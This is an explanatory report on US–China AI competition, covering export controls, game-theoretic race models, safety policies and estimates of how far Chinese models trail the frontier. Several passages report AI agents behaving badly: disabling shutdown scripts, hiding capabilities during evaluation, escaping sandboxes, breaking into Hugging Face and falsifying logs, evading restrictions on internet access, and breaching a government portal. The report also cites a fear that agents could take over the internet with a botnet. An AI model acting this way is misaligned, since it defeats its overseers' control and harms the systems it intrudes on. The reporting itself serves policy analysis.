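# US–China competition and frontier AI safety: Chinese developers, safety commitments and export controls

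## What is in dispute, and what does a reader need to know first?

The United States and China lead the world in building advanced artificial intelligence. Their companies compete, and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military strength. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to Chinese buyers. Both governments also say that advanced AI could cause severe harm, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a dialogue about it.

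American developers and officials often argue that they cannot slow down or accept burdensome safety measures alone, because Chinese developers would catch up. The strength of that argument depends on whether Chinese developers will accept safety commitments that constrain them in practice, and whether American export controls on chips make that more or less likely.

Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, called for slower AI development in a September 2026 essay. He wrote that the slowdown will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese developers will pass them. Zilan Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people in Washington concluded from this that the US should widen its lead before slowing down. They wanted stricter chip controls and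 measures against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked them how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that in practice the answer is always "further", so the need to get ahead first can serve as a permanent reason not to regulate. Chinese institutions object on other grounds. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, lists export controls as an AI safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips, software and services. The state newspaper China Daily wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global" (quoted in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*).

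Neither objection is conclusive. Qian's is a reason to avoid an open-ended race for a bigger lead, but not a lead that the US would trade for something specific. Beijing has an obvious interest in calling the controls unsafe, whether or not they are.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, such as Anthropic's Mythos, at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The frontier keeps moving, so a model that was there two years ago may be ordinary now. Whether the best Chinese models qualify depends on how close to the highest capability a model must be. Developers increasingly run frontier models as agents, giving them tools such as a web browser or a command line and letting them carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

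Building a frontier model takes a lot of compute, or processing power. Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation on two numbers. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. That is about 8.6 million seconds, so the training run uses 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 8.6 × 10⁶, or about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A rival with 1,000 of the same chips would need nearly three years for the same run. This is the basic reasoning behind restricting chips. It holds only if a country short of chips cannot make up for them with something else, and Qian agrees that electricity, at least, is not a substitute. China generates about twice as much power as the US, but its developers lack the advanced chips and memory to turn that power into useful compute.

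Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called its parameters, or weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is open-weight. The developer of a closed model, such as Mythos, keeps the weights private and sells access. TC260 criticizes both kinds. Outsiders can hardly audit a closed model's safeguards, because one company designs them alone. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. A year earlier, worry about the abuse of open models was already growing in China, as Sheehan and Singer found in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), their study of the framework's previous edition.

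A safety commitment is a promise by a developer or a government to test for severe risks and to limit training, use or release if it finds any. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is typical. It defines levels of dangerous capability in areas such as cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons, and sets out the security and deployment measures the company will take in response. The 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve developers with published policies of this kind. Most were American, but they also included Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. None was Chinese, though Chinese developers may still have made other safety commitments.

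Whether a commitment binds in practice is harder to establish, and not only for China. A commitment binds in practice if the developer keeps it even when doing so is expensive, and if outsiders can tell. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some developers appeared to have weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Most scored close to zero on promises to look for risks that nobody had identified before. In September 2026 President Donald Trump asked leading American AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. The Associated Press noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. American developers do not clearly meet the standard either, so the question applies to them as well as to Chinese developers.

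A unilateral measure is a safety step that one developer or country takes without waiting for its rivals to do the same. For example, a company might hold back a finished model for three months of extra testing while its competitors keep releasing theirs.

An export control requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to listed buyers. Nvidia, the American chip designer, needs a licence to sell its H200 chip to a customer in China. Officials have decided such requests case by case since January 2026, instead of presuming a refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026). The controls now extend beyond hardware. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, describes a Commerce Department letter that treats remote use of certain AI models as a controlled release of technology.

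### The main actors

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, Anthropic makes the Claude models and Mythos, and Google makes Gemini. All three keep their strongest models closed. Nvidia designs the chips that most of the industry uses to train its models, so chip controls affect it more directly than any other American company. According to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost and regained his job within eleven days in November 2026, during a scandal over chips that had reached Chinese buyers.

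Two American departments share the policy and sometimes disagree over it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls, while the Treasury, under Secretary Scott Bessent, leads on relations with China. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council also wrote the chip rule that Commerce issued in November 2026. Bessent had just publicly blamed Commerce for leaving Megaspeed, a company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal, off a trade blacklist.

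The government's centre for testing AI models also belongs to Commerce. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred name for the technology. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, that it had no permanent head, and that it had stopped publishing its research. This leaves the American government with little capacity to build on if it ever wants to check anyone's compliance, including that of American companies.

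DeepSeek is the Chinese developer best known abroad. In early 2025 it released a cheap and capable model that convinced many Americans that China was about to catch up. According to Qian, it had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. Alibaba, the online retail and cloud company, and ByteDance, which created TikTok, are far larger businesses that also build their own models. Huawei makes telecoms equipment and phones, and its AI chips are the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.

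The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main internet and AI regulator. It works partly through TC260, which updates the safety framework every year under the CAC's guidance. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs sees these updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence over the field. Concordia AI, a research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, studies AI safety and governance and often explains Chinese policy to foreigners.

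### The risks that both sides name

Official and company documents from the US and China describe surprisingly similar severe risks from AI. Cyberattack is the clearest example. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, writes that an attacker can now use ordinary language to order a complex attack, and that an AI agent may break rules and attack a system on its own initiative to complete a legitimate task. Google DeepMind also defines a capability level for cyber.

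Another shared worry is that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons. The first edition of the Chinese framework, in 2024, included the risk that AI would make it easier for non-experts to design and produce them. In the US, the data company Scale AI worked with CAISI on a test called DualChem, which FedScoop describes in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale gave roughly 30 frontier models 600 dual-use chemistry questions, meaning questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The models got about half right, and the best got about 67 per cent. More worrying, they mostly answered even when they had recognised a question as dual-use. Correct answers on a test are not enough to make a working weapon, but the result suggests that the models' judgement of danger has little effect on whether they answer.

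Another risk is loss of human control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Chinese writing on this has become more concrete. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in 2024 the framework's drafters said only that they could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. By September 2026, TC260 was citing reports that some models had already disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, others had detected that they were being evaluated and hidden what they could do, and some had broken out of test environments into real outside systems. The committee added that AI had begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people might not be able to foresee the speed and direction of its progress.

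Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told CNA that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable, and talk about extinction much less than some Americans do. Each government also tends to see the danger in the other's models. In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten Chinese critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. Two months later, Bessent spoke in an interview of "dangerous" Chinese models in use for cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

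Both men could be right, because a model built in one country can cause harm in the other. Open-weight models cross borders most easily. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese ones are already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee wants an American alternative, so it has reason to stress the danger, but its basic point applies to any popular open model, because each copy has the same flaws and missing safeguards. A closed model can cause harm abroad without being copied there, since an agent running in a Californian data centre can reach a server in Shanghai as easily as one nearby. A pathogen made with an AI model's help would spread regardless of where the model was trained.

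### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

In 2026 AI agents began entering systems without authorisation. In July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what VOA describes as a safety exercise, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more restricted American models had proved less useful. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In August, according to The Straits Times, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the sandbox, or sealed test environment, of Britain's AI Security Institute. When Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September, they agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, as Berkowitz reported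 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. None of this persuaded Trump to slow down. Just after the September summit he told reporters that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", citing its lead over China, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

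## Why does competition with China make it costly to slow down alone?

Trump cited the American lead over China when he refused to slow down AI development. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to work out how much caution a lead allows. The model leaves out a great deal, but it makes clear what the argument depends on.

### A race between two teams

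Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins without a disaster, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

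Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and suppose that the leader has chosen a safety level *s*. The follower can accept defeat. The leader then succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Or the follower can overtake, but to make up the whole lead it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − lead. It then wins, and can expect a payoff of just under *s* − lead. Overtaking is worthwhile if

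*s* − lead > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > lead/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking the follower to overtake, so it chooses lead/*e*, or 1 if lead/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result, min(1, lead/*e*), for teams with public information. Some examples:

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
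| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0% |

In the second row, the follower gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it accepts defeat. To overtake, it would have to cut its safety below 0.3, so it would get slightly less than 0.3. If the leader raised its safety from 0.6 to 0.7, the follower would get 0.35 by accepting defeat and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake.

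Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so a lead of 0.3 is 30 per cent of the delay that complete safety would require. If complete safety meant a year's delay, this lead would be about three and a half months. At full enmity the leader can spend exactly that long on precautions, consistent with Amodei's claim that the lead limits the slowdown. At lower enmity it can spend longer than its lead, because the follower would rather lose to a careful rival than win by taking a large risk.

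The first three rows also show that halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, *e*, but only the follower's *e* appears in the derivation. If the US leads, its room for precautions therefore depends on how much the Chinese side would mind an American win, regardless of how much Washington would mind a Chinese one.

Even this result is slightly optimistic. If the teams choose at the same time, a follower that expects to lose anyway may drop all its precautions, and the leader then loses if its safety level exceeds its lead. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6.

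A bigger problem is that the race model has a single finish line, and only the winner can cause a disaster. OpenAI had not reached that finish line when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If an AI system well behind the frontier can also do serious harm, a longer American lead does less for safety than the formula implies.

### Does it help to know how far ahead the rival is?

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger usually grows as teams learn more about each other. In an example with two teams with full enmity and capabilities each between 0 and 2, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows even its own capability, and there is no disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, their formulas give a 33 per cent chance of disaster. The chance rises to 42 per cent if both capabilities are public.

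A team with private information cuts corners only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. With public information, even a strong leader cuts corners whenever it sees a rival close behind. Public information is sometimes safer, though. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and capabilities run only from 0 to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with public information and 78 per cent with private information. Armstrong and colleagues also admit that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

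Real developers have only partial and outdated information about their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a newer model of competition between AI companies, assumes that rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay, when it deploys them. An American developer can test the Chinese models that are already public but has to guess what else exists, so a cautious planner will assume that its lead is smaller than it appears. This would make the race somewhat worse than the actual gap warrants.

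*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind made development less safe in its experiment. In the 2013 model, a follower's carelessness does harm only if the follower wins. If followers can also cause disasters without winning, and become more reckless as they fall further behind, then widening the lead adds a risk that the formula leaves out.

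### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If a country pauses while its rival continues, its security must fall. The formula leaves out the possibility of disaster, so a pause has no benefit that could offset this loss. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that a government cares only about relative power.

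When developers stand to lose from a disaster, their incentive to race depends on how likely it is. In the game behind the 2026 experiment, two developers that are always safe get 59 points each. A developer that is unsafe against a safe rival gets 121.6 if it avoids disaster, and the safe rival gets 5.4. Two unsafe developers get 68 each if they avoid disaster. When the maximum risk of disaster is below about 51 per cent, the only stable outcome is racing, with both developers unsafe. Above about 92 per cent, the only stable outcome is for both to be safe. Between those levels, both outcomes are stable, so each developer will be safe if it expects the other to be, and unsafe if it doesn't.

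Those thresholds depend on payoffs that the experimenters chose, so they are weak evidence of how high the real risk would have to be. The middle range still matters because players there need assurance about each other more than they need punishments or a bigger lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

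*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of a shared catastrophe deters nobody from racing, however terrible it would be. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, whoever causes it, so the harm appears on both sides of each player's comparison between racing and holding back, and cancels out.

The two results differ on whether holding back makes a player safer. If a Chinese developer would build the same dangerous system a few months later, an American pause mainly changes who causes the disaster. If the pause produces better safety methods that others adopt, or persuades the other side to pause too, it reduces the risk, so the expected harm is no longer the same whether or not the US pauses.

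### The argument in policy

The leading American developers take competition into account in their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped it. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is close to the formula above, in which a developer with a small lead can take few precautions.

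OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

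Any developer could trigger the clause, including a careless American company, but an open-weight Chinese model with dangerous capabilities would be an obvious trigger. The conditions are sensible, though OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them.

OpenAI takes a different approach in an older document, its charter. It promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). In the model's terms, OpenAI is promising very low enmity towards certain rivals. Neither OpenAI nor Washington seems likely to decide that a Chinese company qualifies.

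Anthropic makes the opposite commitment in a policy paper about the US and China in 2028: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." The company would profit from policies that hold back its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to examine its argument carefully but not to reject it.

Trump went further a day after Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Chen in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. Axios reported that he also rejected guardrails, saying that the only one AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". If second place is worth nothing, enmity is at its maximum and a developer can take precautions only as far as its lead allows. A president who believed this could still support precautions that take little time, but Trump showed no interest in identifying them in these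 remarks.

### Two proposals for slowing down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI progress.

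The statement does not call for a pause or mention China. Some signatories were more specific. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the US and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger.

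The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but by one count they made up only 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, though OpenAI did so conditionally, saying that "at some point in the future" AI development may speed up so much that the world will need to pace it, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

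Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wanted to begin at once for two reasons. First, progress had sped up since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could cause catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

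He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access of the kind that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competitors may not legally be able to agree on it by themselves.
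3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Competition with China mainly limits the first two steps of Amodei's plan. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, explains his argument that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and the rental of data centres abroad. He also wanted action against distillation. These controls would protect the American lead, and American companies would then give up part of it to work on safety.

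Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. If the best Chinese developers are less than a year behind, American companies cannot create that much time by themselves. Either export controls must lengthen the lead considerably, or China must slow down too, which would make the third step necessary. Amodei seems to be aware of this, since he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

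His two methods for dealing with China may also conflict. Beijing took the essay as an attempt to hold China back. In a reader's letter, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci objects that a government is unlikely to negotiate after being called a "grave danger". The wording alone probably matters less than he suggests, since governments often negotiate with countries that insult them. But if the chip restrictions make Beijing more hostile to an American win, they raise the follower's enmity while extending the lead, and the formula doesn't show which effect is larger.

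### The pauses of 2026

American developers slowed down several times in 2026 without waiting for China. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in a 31 August post that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

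OpenAI went further in late September, after one of its agents had evaded the restrictions on its internet access during training. It said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It set no end date and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

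Then in November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model in research on future models. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The US administration talks about winning, but it also delayed leading US companies. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI postponed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials examined the model's capabilities.

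These episodes refute the strongest version of the argument, that competition makes any unilateral delay impossible. But the delays with a known length were short. Suppose the American lead is eight months, or about 35 weeks, and Chinese developers keep their pace. A two-week pause would use up about 6 per cent of the lead, and a six-week delay about 17 per cent. A one-year pause would leave American developers four months behind.

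Chinese developers might not keep their pace if American developers paused. If they make part of their progress by distilling American models or using published American research, a pause at the frontier leaves them with less to copy, and the American lead shrinks by less than the length of the pause. A partial pause also gives up less than a full one. OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling their existing models, and the 14-day rule restricts only one use of a new model.

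Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days almost absurdly inadequate. He wants developers to stop, because nobody knows where the critical level of capability lies. If he is right about the danger, the measures a company can realistically take alone are too small to matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also wants more than Amodei proposes, but agrees with Amodei that the US has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

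A legal waiting period would slow a company more than the voluntary one. If a company produced four frontier models a year, a wait of 60 to 90 days for each would keep its newest model out of capabilities research for 8 to 12 months of the year. A law could spread that burden across all American developers, which would remove the fear of losing to a domestic rival, but it would not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot. The pauses of 2026 are good evidence that companies can tolerate a delay of weeks, but almost no evidence about a delay of a year, because nobody has tried one.

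### Is the race partly a product of talk about a race?

Some researchers doubt that the US and China are in the kind of race the model describes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, argues that there is little evidence that China is making a determined national effort to reach superintelligence first, and that American claims about such a race may help cause one. The model shows how this could happen. If talk of victory and defeat raises a follower's enmity from 0.5 to 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 must cut its safety from 0.6 to 0.3, even though nobody's technology has changed.

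In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the belief that makes the race seem necessary, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also implies that racing is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would do this, a country about to be beaten has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader before it finishes. A technology that powerful would also be hard to control, and whoever did control it could threaten democracy at home. They conclude that both countries would do better to hold back, provided that each can trust the other to do so.

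Other critics question how dangerous a Chinese lead would be. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls Amodei's warning about such a lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in frontier models would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would count for so little. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that a government can be authoritarian at home without being a threat abroad, so the relevant question is whether China is aggressive.

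One good reply, which Bauschard partly concedes, is that the US cannot simply stop while China continues. American policymakers cannot be sure what Beijing intends, and intentions can change faster than anyone can rebuild a lost lead. Those who think like Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, would add that standing still while a rival races is the worse mistake because it could be irreversible, whereas racing against a rival that is not racing wastes money. That comparison leaves out the risk of disaster from racing itself, which is what worries Katzke and Futerman.

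The stronger part of the reply is that competition does not require a national plan or any talk of one. A Chinese company that stays eight months behind because it wants customers limits a year-long American pause as much as a state project would. A company that wants sales has less reason to risk a disaster in order to come first than a government that fears defeat. So if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China, American developers still face pressure, but an agreement to relieve it should be easier to reach than Washington assumes.

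## How far behind are Chinese developers?

Chinese competition limits an American pause much less if Chinese developers trail by eight months than if they trail by two. Estimates of the lag published in 2026 cover that whole range, sometimes for the same model. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, while the US government's tests put it about eight months behind. The estimates differ mostly because they use different tests, and partly because people define the lag differently.

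### Measuring a lag in months

The simplest way to measure a model's lag is to count the time between the date a rival first scored at least as high and the model's own release. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) applies this method to an index of hard benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) from the company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

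The leaders reached GLM-5.2's June level 3.4 months before it did. That lag does not measure how long Z.ai will need to get from 51 to 60, which could take longer if the frontier has sped up. The lag also grows by a day every day until the next release, so an estimate made on release day is the lowest.

A gap in scores is harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 3 per cent in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. To turn those 2.3 points into months, we would need to know how quickly scores on that benchmark were rising. If the leading models can already solve most of a test, a large difference in ability may barely show in the scores.

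Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This rule is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in just 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. If the open model's score has to be higher outright, the lag is six months. The average gap in index points was 8 (90 per cent interval 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same data could therefore give a lag of four, six or about eight months, depending on the measure used.

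Epoch compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with US ones, but the distinction makes little difference in this period. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, slightly above the 150.2 of Alibaba's flagship, Qwen 3.6 Max. Epoch warns that its estimate may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more for public ones, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

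Government testers try to address the tuning problem with held-out tasks, which developers have not seen. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI, the US testing centre, used 16 benchmarks and 35 models to estimate the trend. Its statistical model gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model therefore has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts ability into points, and every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance.

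The individual results explain why DeepSeek and CAISI could disagree so much:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (OTIS-AIME, public) | 97% | 100% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 79% |
| Moving software to another language (PortBench, private) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

The models appear equal on the mathematics test. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it did not pick them because the Chinese model failed them. It also ran the model on its own servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, to check that a bad set-up was not lowering the model's results. I therefore put more weight on the eight-month estimate than on the two-month one for this model, though not for every Chinese model.

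### The estimates for 2026

GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was released two months before it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in cyber skills to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had said that its coding ability was between that of two newer Claude models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent.

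Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same two Chinese models. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind. One of the simulations, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier even then.

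The lag of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. But AISI warns against applying the result beyond cyber skills. It also declines to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the results may slightly understate their abilities.

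Moonshot's Kimi K3 was released in July with scores near the top. In *Import AI 465* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that it typically matched or trailed the best American models on the benchmarks they all report, but that its brittleness suggested tuning for those benchmarks. Government testers then found a wide gap in cyber capabilities. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, control over what the target computer runs, in 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, but completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The testers did not give the gap in months.

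The autumn's results concern GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that it was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber skills. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, estimated a lag of about four months. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, just below Mythos's 14 per cent. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

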